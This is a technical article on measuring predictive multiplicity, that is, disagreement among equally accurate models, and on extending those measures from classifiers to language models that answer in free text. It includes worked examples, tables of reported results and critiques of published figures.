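# Measuring predictive multiplicity in language models that answer in free text

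## How disagreement among equally accurate classifiers is measured

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models perform about equally well on a task but give conflicting predictions on individual inputs. For example, a bank might train two models to predict loan defaults, find that both are right 85% of the time, and deploy one of them. Most applicants would get the same answer from either model, but for the rest, the bank's arbitrary choice of model decides whether they get the loan.

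Leo Breiman described the underlying problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) and named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022), Breiman had retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He worried about explanation, because an analyst with 32 equally good models that each give a different picture of the data has no grounds for believing any one picture. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examined predictions instead and introduced the two measures that have since become standard.

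These measures are defined for classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. They do not apply directly to language models that answer in sentences. Adapting them requires knowing what each measure computes and what it depends on.

### The Rashomon set, discrepancy and ambiguity

Every measure of multiplicity starts from a set of models that count as equally good. Take a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ (all linear classifiers on a given list of features, say), a reference model $h_0$, usually the one with the lowest error, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference model:

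$$S_\epsilon = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \mathrm{err}(h) - \mathrm{err}(h_0) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the share of the $n$ inputs on which $h$ is wrong. The definition includes a tolerance because error rates are estimates, and a model that does half a percentage point worse on these inputs may do better in use. Hsu and Calmon suggest taking the tolerance from a confidence interval around the best measured loss. The interval shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the tolerance is on the order of one percentage point for 10,000 test inputs.

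Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if someone swapped the reference model for one other member of the set:

$$\delta_\epsilon = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_i(h)$$

Ambiguity is the share of inputs whose prediction would change under at least one member of the set:

$$\alpha_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} c_i(h)$$

In both formulas, $c_i(h)$ equals 1 when the rival model's label $h(x_i)$ for input $i$ differs from the reference model's label $h_0(x_i)$, and 0 when the two match. The formulas differ only in where they take the maximum. Discrepancy takes it outside the sum, so a single rival model has to produce all the changed predictions. Ambiguity takes it inside the sum, so each input may have its own rival.

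A small example makes the difference concrete. Five inputs all have the true label 1, and four models each get four of them right.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

Swapping the reference model for A changes no predictions. Swapping it for B changes the predictions for inputs 4 and 5, and swapping it for C changes those for inputs 3 and 5. Discrepancy is 2/5 because a single swap changes at most two of the five predictions. Ambiguity is 3/5 because the predictions for three inputs (3, 4 and 5) change under at least one swap. If each input were a person, the choice of model would matter to three people, although any single switch would affect at most two.

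Ambiguity can never be smaller than discrepancy, and the gap can grow as models are added. Adding a fifth model that errs only on input 2 raises ambiguity to 4/5 but leaves discrepancy at 2/5. Discrepancy is bounded because at least one of two models is wrong wherever they disagree, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their total errors. Marx and colleagues state this as $\delta_\epsilon \le 2\,\mathrm{err}(h_0) + \epsilon$. In the example, the baseline error is 0.2 and the tolerance is zero, so the discrepancy of 2/5 equals the bound. Ambiguity has no such bound, since each added model can err on different inputs. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each 75% accurate. Any two classifiers differ on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, but every point is in dispute, so ambiguity is 100%.

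Some later papers define ambiguity by disagreement between any two members of the set, rather than between a member and the reference model. The two definitions are equivalent if the reference model belongs to the set, because when two members give an input different labels, at least one of those labels differs from the reference model's.

### Averages instead of worst cases

Ambiguity and discrepancy are both worst-case measures. One eccentric model in a set of a thousand can push both up. Pairwise disagreement is the corresponding average, the share of model pairs that give different labels to an input. For $K$ models it is

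$$d(x_i) = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<k} \mathbb{1}[h_j(x_i) \neq h_k(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Four models make six pairs. On inputs 1 and 2, no pairs disagree. On inputs 3 and 4, one model differs from the other three, so three of the six pairs disagree. On input 5, the models split two against two, so four of the six pairs disagree. The mean fraction of disagreeing pairs over the five inputs is (0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3)/5, or 1/3.

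Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, work with the complement, which they call self-consistency: the probability that two models agree on an input. If $B$ models split into $B_0$ predicting 0 and $B_1$ predicting 1, the estimate is

$$\widehat{SC}(x) = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With many models, self-consistency ranges from about 0.5, when they split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. With only four models it can be lower, as on input 5 above, where it is 1/3. The formula doesn't use the true label, so models can be perfectly self-consistent even when they are all wrong.

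For Cooper and colleagues, though, self-consistency is a property of a learning procedure. They train the same algorithm on many random resamples of the training data (bootstrapping) and keep even the less accurate models. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) extend the measure to Rashomon sets and to any finite set of models, where it equals one minus pairwise disagreement. They also derive the lowest average agreement possible for a set of a given size and accuracy. For four models that are each wrong on one input in five, the minimum is 0.6, reached when no two models share an error. The example above has an average agreement of 2/3 because the reference model and model A fail on the same input.

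### How large the numbers are in practice

Recidivism prediction has been the usual test bed. Marx and colleagues used data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Their version covers 5,380 people, and the task is to predict rearrest for any crime. The best linear classifier had a training error of 32.7%. Among classifiers with an error within one percentage point of that, they found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. This means that one of these classifiers reverses the best one's prediction for about one person in six, and that more than two people in five have their prediction reversed by at least one of them.

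These figures are exact, which is not possible for larger models. To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues used an optimisation program to find, for each person, the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction. If the classifier's error stayed within the tolerance, the person counted towards the ambiguity figure. The search covered every linear classifier, including those that no ordinary training run would produce. Across eight recidivism datasets, the share of people with conflicting predictions at the 1% tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. The share could also differ by race. On a dataset about violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians.

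They then repeated the COMPAS measurement by fitting 1,100 logistic regression models with different regularisation settings and comparing those. Discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity was 10%. The problem was the same, but this method put less effort into finding models that disagree. An ordinary pool of trained models can therefore prove that multiplicity exists, but a low figure does not prove that it is absent. Nobody can search the whole class of neural networks, so published figures for them are in effect lower bounds.

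In 2026, Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and built 78 alternative scoring models of similar accuracy. When they tested the models on people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed on a randomly picked person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. Pairwise disagreement was therefore 9%, and ambiguity was a little over 30%. The models agreed this often even though their coefficients varied a good deal, which means their errors largely fell on the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their constraints may have increased agreement, which seems plausible. Each model had to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and keep error rates similar across demographic groups. But they searched for fair models, so a search for conflicting ones, like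 the one Marx and colleagues ran, might well have found ambiguity higher than 30%.

Cooper and colleagues found more disagreement on COMPAS using random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees). Across 101 bootstrapped forests, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5, which made their classification as arbitrary as a coin toss.

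### Measures for models that output probabilities

Many classifiers compute a score first and turn it into a label by applying a cut-off. Suppose one model gives a binary outcome a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51. With a cut-off at 0.5 they count as flatly contradicting each other, though they hold nearly the same view. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) deals with this by redefining ambiguity and discrepancy so that an input counts as conflicting only if its risk estimate moves by at least a chosen amount. The same paper introduces the viable prediction range, the interval from the lowest to the highest risk estimate that any member of the Rashomon set gives an input:

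$$\left[\min_{h \in S_\epsilon} h(x_i),\ \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} h(x_i)\right]$$

A range of 0.30 to 0.34 would trouble few people, but a range of 0.10 to 0.70 means that one can learn very little about the person from the model class at that level of accuracy.

A range works for a single probability but not for a distribution over many classes. Hsu and Calmon proposed Rashomon capacity for the general case. It measures how much an output distribution reveals about which model in the set produced it. If all the models give an input the same distribution, seeing the output tells an observer nothing about its origin. If each gives a different class with certainty, the output identifies the model. Formally,

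$$m_C(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P_M}\ \inf_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_M}\, D_{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big)$$

The computation gives each model a weight, $P_M$, and finds the distribution $q$ that is closest, on weighted average, to the models' outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average divergence of the outputs from $q$ is their spread, and $C(x)$ is the largest spread, in bits, that any choice of weights can produce. Information theorists call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel.

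Raising 2 to that power gives the capacity, a number between 1 and the number of classes that is roughly how many classes the models are split between. For the 0.49 and 0.51 models it is about 1.0002, but applying the cut-off first raises it to 2. On hard labels, the share of inputs with a capacity above 1 is the ambiguity. In the five-input example, the capacity is 1 on inputs 1 and 2 and 2 on the other three, so the ambiguity is 3/5. The same construction extends to groups of free-text answers that share a meaning, which makes it useful for language models.

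Hsu and Calmon also prove that for any one input, a few models, no more than the number of classes, are enough to produce the full spread. Their search uses this result. It starts from a trained network and adjusts the weights to raise one class's score on that input as far as possible without leaving the Rashomon set. The search found more multiplicity than retraining 100 networks from different random starting points did, which matches the earlier comparison of 10% and 44%.

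### The size of the set

The Rashomon ratio is about something else: how common good models are. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class of models:

$$\hat{R}_{ratio}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon) = \frac{\mathcal{V}(S_\epsilon)}{\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{H})}$$

The volume $\mathcal{V}$ is a count when the class is finite. If the class contained every possible labelling of the five inputs above, it would have 32 members. Six of them make at most one error, so the ratio at a tolerance of 0.2 would be 6/32. Semenova and colleagues take a large ratio as a sign that the problem is easy and that a simple, accurate model probably exists. The ratio depends heavily on the denominator. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports the ratio for 19 datasets, where it fell as the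 class of models grew more complex. Hsu and Calmon's estimates for neural networks with millions of parameters were almost all zero, and for fine-tuned language models it is unclear what the denominator should be.

A large Rashomon set does not imply much disagreement either. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random-number generator. Depending on the pool, the seed changed the initial weights, the order of the training data, or the pattern of dropout, which switches off random units during training. On tabular data, changing the initial weights tended to give the smallest Rashomon sets and the most ambiguity. Changing the data order usually gave the largest sets, and their members mostly agreed.

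Their results for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, also show that ambiguity can be much higher than the disagreement between any two networks. The networks were all close to 86% accurate, yet ambiguity reached about 50%. Two networks that each misclassify 14% of the images can disagree on at most 28% of them, so the conflicts must have accumulated across the pool.

### Multiplicity and uncertainty

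Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between equally accurate models, which is different from uncertainty in a single model's prediction. Suppose every model in the Rashomon set assigns a loan applicant a 50% chance of default, because half of all similar applicants default. The prediction is as uncertain as possible, but replacing one model with another would not change it, so there is no multiplicity. If one model instead assigns the applicant a 5% chance and another assigns 95%, both predictions are confident, and the conflict is visible only when they are compared.

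Calibration does not remove the problem either. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk go on to reoffend. Calibration concerns averages over many people, and Hsu and Calmon point out that equally calibrated models can still disagree about one person.

In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity and defined it by which models are compared. Research on uncertainty and variance covers arbitrariness in learned predictions broadly, while multiplicity covers only arbitrariness among "good models", those that pass the developer's selection criteria and so might be used. By that standard, Cooper and colleagues measured variance with their bootstrapped forests, because they did not screen the forests for accuracy. Still, uncertainty, variance and multiplicity often occur together. Singh and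 Castillo found that disagreement was concentrated among people whose scores were close to the cut-off, where each model was also least certain.

### What changes when the model writes its answer

A language model also computes probabilities, but for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It builds an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions and answers from one field. In fine-tuning, the random seed determines details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds are the nearest equivalent of Breiman's retrained networks. Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Near zero, it picks the most probable token almost every time. At 1, it picks tokens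 in proportion to their probabilities, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. A judge model is a language model that researchers use to classify answers or to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

The classical formulas are hard to apply to language models that answer in free text because the symbol $h(x_i)$ assumes that a model has one output for each input. A language model with a temperature above zero can give different answers to the same question asked twice. Two models may then appear to disagree when either one would also have given different answers if asked again.

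The formulas also require a clear way to tell whether two outputs are equal. Labels provide one, but free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words. "Take it with food" and "never on an empty stomach" give the same advice but have no words in common, so a rule that compares strings of characters would record a conflict. Equality between labels is also transitive, meaning that if one label equals a second and the second equals a third, the first equals the third. The argument that both versions of ambiguity give the same number depends on this property, which a looser test of sameness may not have.

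In every formula above, performance is also a single number that everyone accepts, usually an error rate or a loss. Ganesh and colleagues find this too narrow even for classifiers, because developers also select models on other criteria. With free text, a person or a judge model has to grade the answers before an error rate can be calculated, and two graders with different standards can admit different models to the Rashomon set.

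## Language models whose answers are reduced to fixed labels

The easiest way to measure multiplicity in a language model is to restrict it to a fixed list of answers and record which one it picks. Each input then has a single label, so the classical formulas apply unchanged.

Researchers commonly get the label in one of two ways. They can fine-tune the model to reply with a class name, such as "yes" or "no", and take the class to which it gives the highest probability. Or they can leave the model unchanged, compute the probability it assigns to each possible label, and record the most probable one. Neither method draws tokens at random, so the label changes only if the model or the prompt changes.

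Reducing an answer to a fixed label discards everything else in the answer. Suppose two models answer a patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe for them. One writes "yes, for a day or two, but ask your doctor first" and the other writes "yes, for as long as the pain lasts". Both answers are labelled "yes", so the measured disagreement is zero. If answers with the same meaning always get the same label, labelling written answers can hide conflicts but cannot create them. Picking the most probable option from a list can also create conflicts, because that option may be something the model would never have written.

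### Fine-tuning one model with many seeds

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of arbitrary predictions by language models that classify text for online moderation. Its measure, arbitrariness, is a form of ambiguity that gives the share of texts on which at least two models in the set disagree.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, used this measure to study small variations in fine-tuning, mainly changes of random seed. Their tasks come from tables in which each row describes, for example, a loan applicant or a patient. A program turns each row into sentences such as "The age is 42", and the language model reads them and answers with a class. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained models, T0 and FLAN-T5, each on 64,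 128 or 512 labelled examples. They repeated every fine-tuning 40 times with different seeds and set the tolerance at two percentage points of accuracy.

The table gives some of their results. German Credit is about whether a borrower is a good risk, Heart about whether a patient has coronary artery disease, and Car about the condition of a car.

| Base model and dataset | Training examples | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Mean pairwise disagreement | Mean accuracy |
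|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, German Credit | 64 | 18% | 10% | 6% | 71% |
| T0, German Credit | 512 | 23% | 12% | 7% | 72% |
| FLAN-T5, German Credit | 64 | 18.5% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 64.9% |
| FLAN-T5, German Credit | 512 | 35.5% | 16.5% | 12.9% | 69.4% |
| T0, Heart | 64 | 6% | 4% | 2% | 78% |
| T0, Heart | 512 | 18% | 7% | 5% | 82% |
| T0, Car | 64 | 19% | 10% | 6% | 81% |
| T0, Car | 512 | 8% | 4% | 2% | 94% |

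With T0 and 512 training examples, replacing the reference model changes the result for at most 12% of the borrowers in German Credit, but 23% of them get conflicting results from the 40 models. More training data did not reliably reduce ambiguity. Going from 64 to 512 examples cut it by more than half on Car but tripled it on Heart, although accuracy rose on both. Results were similar with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones.

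But some of the published averages cannot be right. On Adult, a census dataset with two classes, T0 with 64 examples has a reported ambiguity of 10% and a mean pairwise disagreement of 7%. With 40 models, at most 400 of the 780 pairs (51%) can disagree on any input, which happens when the models split 20 against 20. An ambiguity of 10% therefore allows a mean pairwise disagreement of at most about 5%. The rows in the table above pass this check.

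### Why confident predictions can still change

Fine-tuning a model 40 times takes a lot of compute, so Hamman and colleagues looked for a way to detect predictive multiplicity from a single model. They tested confidence, the probability that a model gives to its own prediction, by fine-tuning several models on artificial data with only two features, which let them map every prediction. The models had similar accuracy, but their maps contained scattered patches of the wrong class, even deep inside regions where a model should be confident, and the patches moved from seed to seed. An input can therefore get a confident prediction from one model and fall inside a patch in another.

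Their alternative, local stability, checks the neighbourhood of an input as well as the input itself. A language model converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The method draws $k$ random points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ within a distance $\sigma$ of the input's embedding $x$ and records the probability $f$ that the model gives to the predicted class at each point:

$$S_{k,\sigma}(x, f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |f(x) - f(x_i)|$$

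The first term is the average confidence on nearby inputs, and the second is a penalty for fluctuation. If an input and all its neighbours have a confidence of 0.9, local stability is 0.9. If the input's confidence is still 0.9 but half of its neighbours have 0.9 and half have 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.3, so local stability is 0.3.

Hamman and colleagues tested the measure by ranking inputs by their local stability in one model and comparing that ranking with the actual disagreement among the 40 models. On Heart with 128 training examples, the rank correlation with pairwise disagreement was 0.90 in absolute value for local stability, against 0.46 for confidence. On Car it was 0.91 against 0.26. Local stability did better in most of their comparisons, but with 512 examples on Car its correlation was 0.59, against 0.94 for confidence.

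Hamman and colleagues also measured local stability on about 100,000 hospital stays, where the task is to predict readmission within 30 days. Of the test predictions, 20% had a confidence of at least 0.75 but a local stability below 0.75. They present this as evidence that confidence can mask unreliability, but they did not check whether those predictions really change between runs. They trained only one model on this dataset because training 40 would have taken more than five days. The same breakdown puts 22% of predictions in a class with low confidence and high stability, which the formula rules out. Each neighbour contributes $f(x_i) - |f(x) - f(x_i)|$, which is never more than $f(x)$, so local stability cannot exceed confidence. The comparisons with 40 retrained models are better evidence for the same claim.

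Local stability also comes with a theoretical guarantee. It treats the fine-tuned model as a random draw $F$ and assumes that the draws centre on a target function $\bar{f}$, so that averaging the predictions of all possible runs would give exactly $\bar{f}(x)$. It further assumes that, on average over the neighbourhood of $x$, each draw stays within $\alpha$ of the target in value and within $t$ in slope, and that a constant $L$ limits how sharply either function curves. Then, for any margin $\epsilon$ larger than $2(\alpha + t\sigma)$ plus a term of order $L\sigma^2$,

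$$\Pr\big(\bar{f}(x) \ge S_{k,\sigma}(x, F) - \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \exp\left(\frac{-k\epsilon^2}{32}\right)$$

If one model has high local stability at an input, the average prediction of all the models is unlikely to be much lower than that stability.

In practice the guarantee is weak. Hamman and colleagues used 30 neighbours, for which the formula gives a probability of only 21%, even with a margin as wide as 0.5. A 95% guarantee with a margin of 0.1 would require about 9,600 neighbours. The constants $\alpha$, $t$ and $L$ are unknown, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can't be computed directly. The bound also applies only to an average, so if $\bar{f}(x)$ is 0.8, one model in five could still give the opposite label with complete certainty. The theorem therefore adds little to the case for local stability, which rests on the measured correlations.

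### Steady accuracy and changing answers

Developers who repeat a fine-tuning run with several seeds usually report the mean accuracy and its spread, but a small spread does not show that the runs agree on individual inputs. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured both the spread and this agreement for ten seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (about 350 million parameters) and Llama3.2-3B (about 3.2 billion). Their consistency score is the mean agreement between two runs, taken over all 45 pairs.

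On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions have the same meaning, RoBERTa-large had a mean accuracy of 92.00% with a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points, but two runs gave different labels to 4.4% of the question pairs. On average, both runs were right on 89.8% of the pairs and both were wrong on 5.8%. Exactly one run was right on the remaining 4.4%, and accuracy barely changed between runs because each was right on about half of these pairs. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, two runs of Llama3.2-3B disagreed on 13% of inputs, while the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.57 points.

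Some of the other results are poor evidence of multiplicity. On COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, RoBERTa-large had a mean accuracy of 73% with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points, and two runs agreed on only 65% of inputs. Runs that differ this much in accuracy are not equally good models, and Bui and colleagues did not screen them for accuracy. Much of the disagreement probably comes from runs that failed to learn the task.

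The experiments used LoRA for Llama3.2-3B and full fine-tuning for RoBERTa-large. Accuracy varied less across the LoRA runs on most tasks, but their individual predictions were not systematically more consistent. Because both the model and the fine-tuning method differed, the comparison cannot show which one made accuracy more stable. It does show that overall accuracy can be more stable while individual predictions remain about as unstable.

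The consistency formula could also be applied to outputs other than labels, because it includes a scoring function that compares two outputs. Bui and colleagues list possible functions for other language tasks, but they tested only exact matches between labels.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Many people who build products on language models never fine-tune one. They choose a prompt, and several prompts may work equally well. In *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, Ganesh (2025) used the term prompt multiplicity for the problem that different prompts can give about the same overall performance but different individual outputs. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured it for factual questions in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They kept the formulas for ambiguity and self-consistency but replaced the Rashomon set with a set of prompt formats, keeping the model fixed.

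They tested 16 openly available models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, after adjusting for length because longer options would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the option's tokens. How they varied the prompt depended on the benchmark. For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they put the six sample questions at the start of the prompt into 50 different orders. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options 20 times. Wiki-FACTOR has neither sample questions nor listed options, so they had another model paraphrase the text in ten ways.

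On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat had an accuracy of 34.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the 20 orders, but its answer changed on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was about as accurate, at 34.6%, but its answer changed on only 31.0% of them. This share, called ambiguity, ranged from 31% to 70% across the 16 models and was above 50% for ten of them.

One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. The basic version of Llama3-8B picked different drugs depending on the order of the options, while the Instruct version always picked tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Testing each question once would record the same error for both. Ganesh and colleagues separate the two cases by self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer. They call an answer prompt-agnostic if that chance is at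 least 80%, and otherwise class it as randomness, even when the default prompt produces the right answer. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25% to 30%, but the models were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of the questions.

It is less clear how much of the ambiguity on Med-HALT reflects doubt about medicine. A model that always picks the first option would choose a different drug after nearly every shuffle. Earlier studies had found that the order of options affects language models' choices, which is why Ganesh and colleagues varied it. Sensitivity to order is a weakness if the model will be used to answer multiple-choice questions. But free text has no options to shuffle, so the Med-HALT figures do not predict how often the written answers would conflict.

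Comparisons between benchmarks are also risky. Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it, and the benchmarks had 10, 20 or 50 prompts each. The definition also has no tolerance that would exclude prompts that perform badly. This makes little difference on most Med-HALT tests, because accuracy hardly varied. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the accuracy of Llama3-8B had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, so some of its 44% ambiguity must come from prompts that were worse than others. Low ambiguity can mislead too. Bloom-7.1B had an ambiguity of 0.6% on FEVER but an accuracy of 50.0%, presumably because it gave almost every claim the same label.

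Confidence may be a better guide to prompt multiplicity than to changes of seed. Ganesh and colleagues took four scores that other researchers use to detect false answers and compared their averages across the 16 models. On TruthfulQA, average perplexity differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers (p < 0.001) but not between correct and incorrect ones (p = 0.899). Across the four scores and three benchmarks, consistent and inconsistent answers differed significantly (at the 5% level) in 11 of 12 comparisons, while correct and incorrect answers did so in six. These tests compare averages, so they do not show how reliably a score would sort individual questions. It makes sense, though, that a model's probabilities would be more informative about its own behaviour under another prompt than about another model's behaviour.

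### Comparing models from different developers

A bank or an employer may also choose between models trained by different companies. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 such models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. They included open models with 1 to 141 billion parameters and leading commercial models.

Gorecki and Hardt tested two opposing worries, multiplicity and monoculture. In a monoculture, all the models behave alike, so a person rejected by one is rejected by all. They found some support for each worry. The models resembled one another, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and changing the prompt of a single model produced some variety. They conclude that the most realistic outcome lies between the two extremes.

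Whether two models agree unusually often depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway. Suppose each model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent and all questions are equally hard, they agree on 52% of the questions. Now suppose that every model gets half of the questions right because they are so easy, and that each model is right 20% of the time on the other half, with errors still independent. Accuracy is still 60%, but the models agree on 84% of the questions. An observed agreement of 80% would look suspiciously high if all questions were assumed to be equally hard, but slightly low if half were assumed to be easy.

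Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of monoculture can almost vanish depending on the analyst's baseline for independence and choice of models and questions. The same applies to findings of multiplicity, since disagreement is the complement of agreement. A raw disagreement rate is still a fact about the models tested, but calling it excessive requires a baseline, which the analyst must justify.

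### The missing step to free text

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi deliberately excluded free-form answers, although they acknowledge that people mostly use language models to produce them. They wanted to study the language model's consistency in isolation, and evaluating free-form answers would require another component, usually a judge model. They consider the validity and reliability of such judges an open concern.

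Their experiment with document retrieval supports the caution. They added a search program that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and puts them into the prompt. Accuracy improved, but many questions that had produced the same error under every prompt now produced varying answers. Rewording the question often made the program retrieve different documents, especially for questions with inconsistent answers. On Wiki-FACTOR, with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the retrieved documents changed for 73% of these questions, compared with 27% of those with consistently correct answers. A judge model could similarly add instability after the language model has answered.

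In their January 2026 tutorial at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, *The Many Faces of Multiplicity in ML*, Ganesh and Watson-Daniels still listed the move from classification to generation as an open problem. They observe that choosing between discrete classes works well for traditional models but is not how people use generative ones. For generative AI, they offer only what they call a loose definition of multiplicity, in which outputs vary across similar models or similar prompts. Measuring multiplicity under this definition requires rules for which models count as similar and which outputs count as different.

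## Choosing which fine-tuned models count as equally good

To build a Rashomon set, an analyst needs a performance score, a tolerance and a rule for what may differ between the models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes equally good models as those with similar performance on a chosen metric. Most free-text questions have many acceptable answers, so the choice of metric can determine which models are included in the set.

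### Four criteria for free text

Held-out loss is the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to reference answers it did not see in training. Computing it takes little compute and requires no judge. But the model generates no answers during the test, so a model that tends to use different wording from the references can score badly even if its answers would be good.

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences between answers to rate an answer's quality with a single number. To use it as a criterion, the analyst samples answers from each run and averages their scores.

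A judged win rate is how often a judge model picks a run's answer over the reference run's answer to the same prompt. A run as good as the reference wins about half the time.

The compliance rate is the share of sampled answers that meet a written specification. A specification might require every answer about a drug to give the maximum daily dose and say when to see a doctor. The compliance rate is the closest of the four to an error rate, but it does not measure anything the specification leaves out.

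Only held-out loss is standard in research on multiplicity. The other three criteria are direct constructions from common ways of evaluating language models.

In this example with invented numbers, a company fine-tunes a model on pharmacy questions four times, changing only the random seed. It uses the first run as the reference and scores all four models on 500 prompts.

| | Held-out loss | Reward score | Win rate against reference | Compliance |
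|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 1.20 | 2.10 | n/a | 94% |
| Needed to enter the set | at most 1.22 | at least 2.00 | at least 45% | at least 92% |
| Run A | 1.21 (in) | 1.70 (out) | 48% (in) | 95% (in) |
| Run B | 1.27 (out) | 2.15 (in) | 53% (in) | 93% (in) |
| Run C | 1.20 (in) | 2.05 (in) | 49% (in) | 86% (out) |

Run A writes blunt answers, which the reward model scores poorly. Run B gives sound advice in words far from the reference answers, and run C often leaves out when to see a doctor. Each criterion admits a different set of runs, and no rival passes all four. Multiplicity concerns models that someone might deploy, so the sensible criterion is the one the company would use to accept or reject a run. Disagreement with run C therefore doesn't count as multiplicity if the company would never ship that run.

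Companies often apply several criteria at once. Ganesh and colleagues allow for this by giving each metric $i$ its own difference function $\delta_i$ and tolerance $\epsilon_i$. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if

$$\delta_i(h_1, h_2) \le \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Taken literally, this comparison of pairs does not always produce a well-defined set. With a tolerance of two points, a run with 90% compliance matches one with 92%, which matches one with 94%, but the 90% and 94% runs do not match. Comparing every run with one fixed reference avoids this problem. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) does this with a reference model that performs satisfactorily. Ganesh and colleagues' example of $\delta_i$ is an absolute difference in accuracy, which would also exclude runs that are much better than the reference. The thresholds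 in the table exclude only runs that are worse.

Adding a criterion cannot enlarge the set of models that count as equally good, so ambiguity and discrepancy cannot rise, but pairwise disagreement can. For example, if two of three models agree on an input and the new criterion removes one of those two, the share of disagreeing pairs rises from 2/3 to 1.

A model with a good average score can also fail on one kind of prompt. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, studied this problem for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data, where a model can pass on the combined score and still fail for individual members. They define one set of models by the combined score, another by requiring a given share of members to accept the model, and a separate set for each member. The same definitions work with prompt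 topics in place of members. For example, a pharmacy could require every run to pass on questions about pregnancy as well as on average.

### Tolerances and the choice of reference

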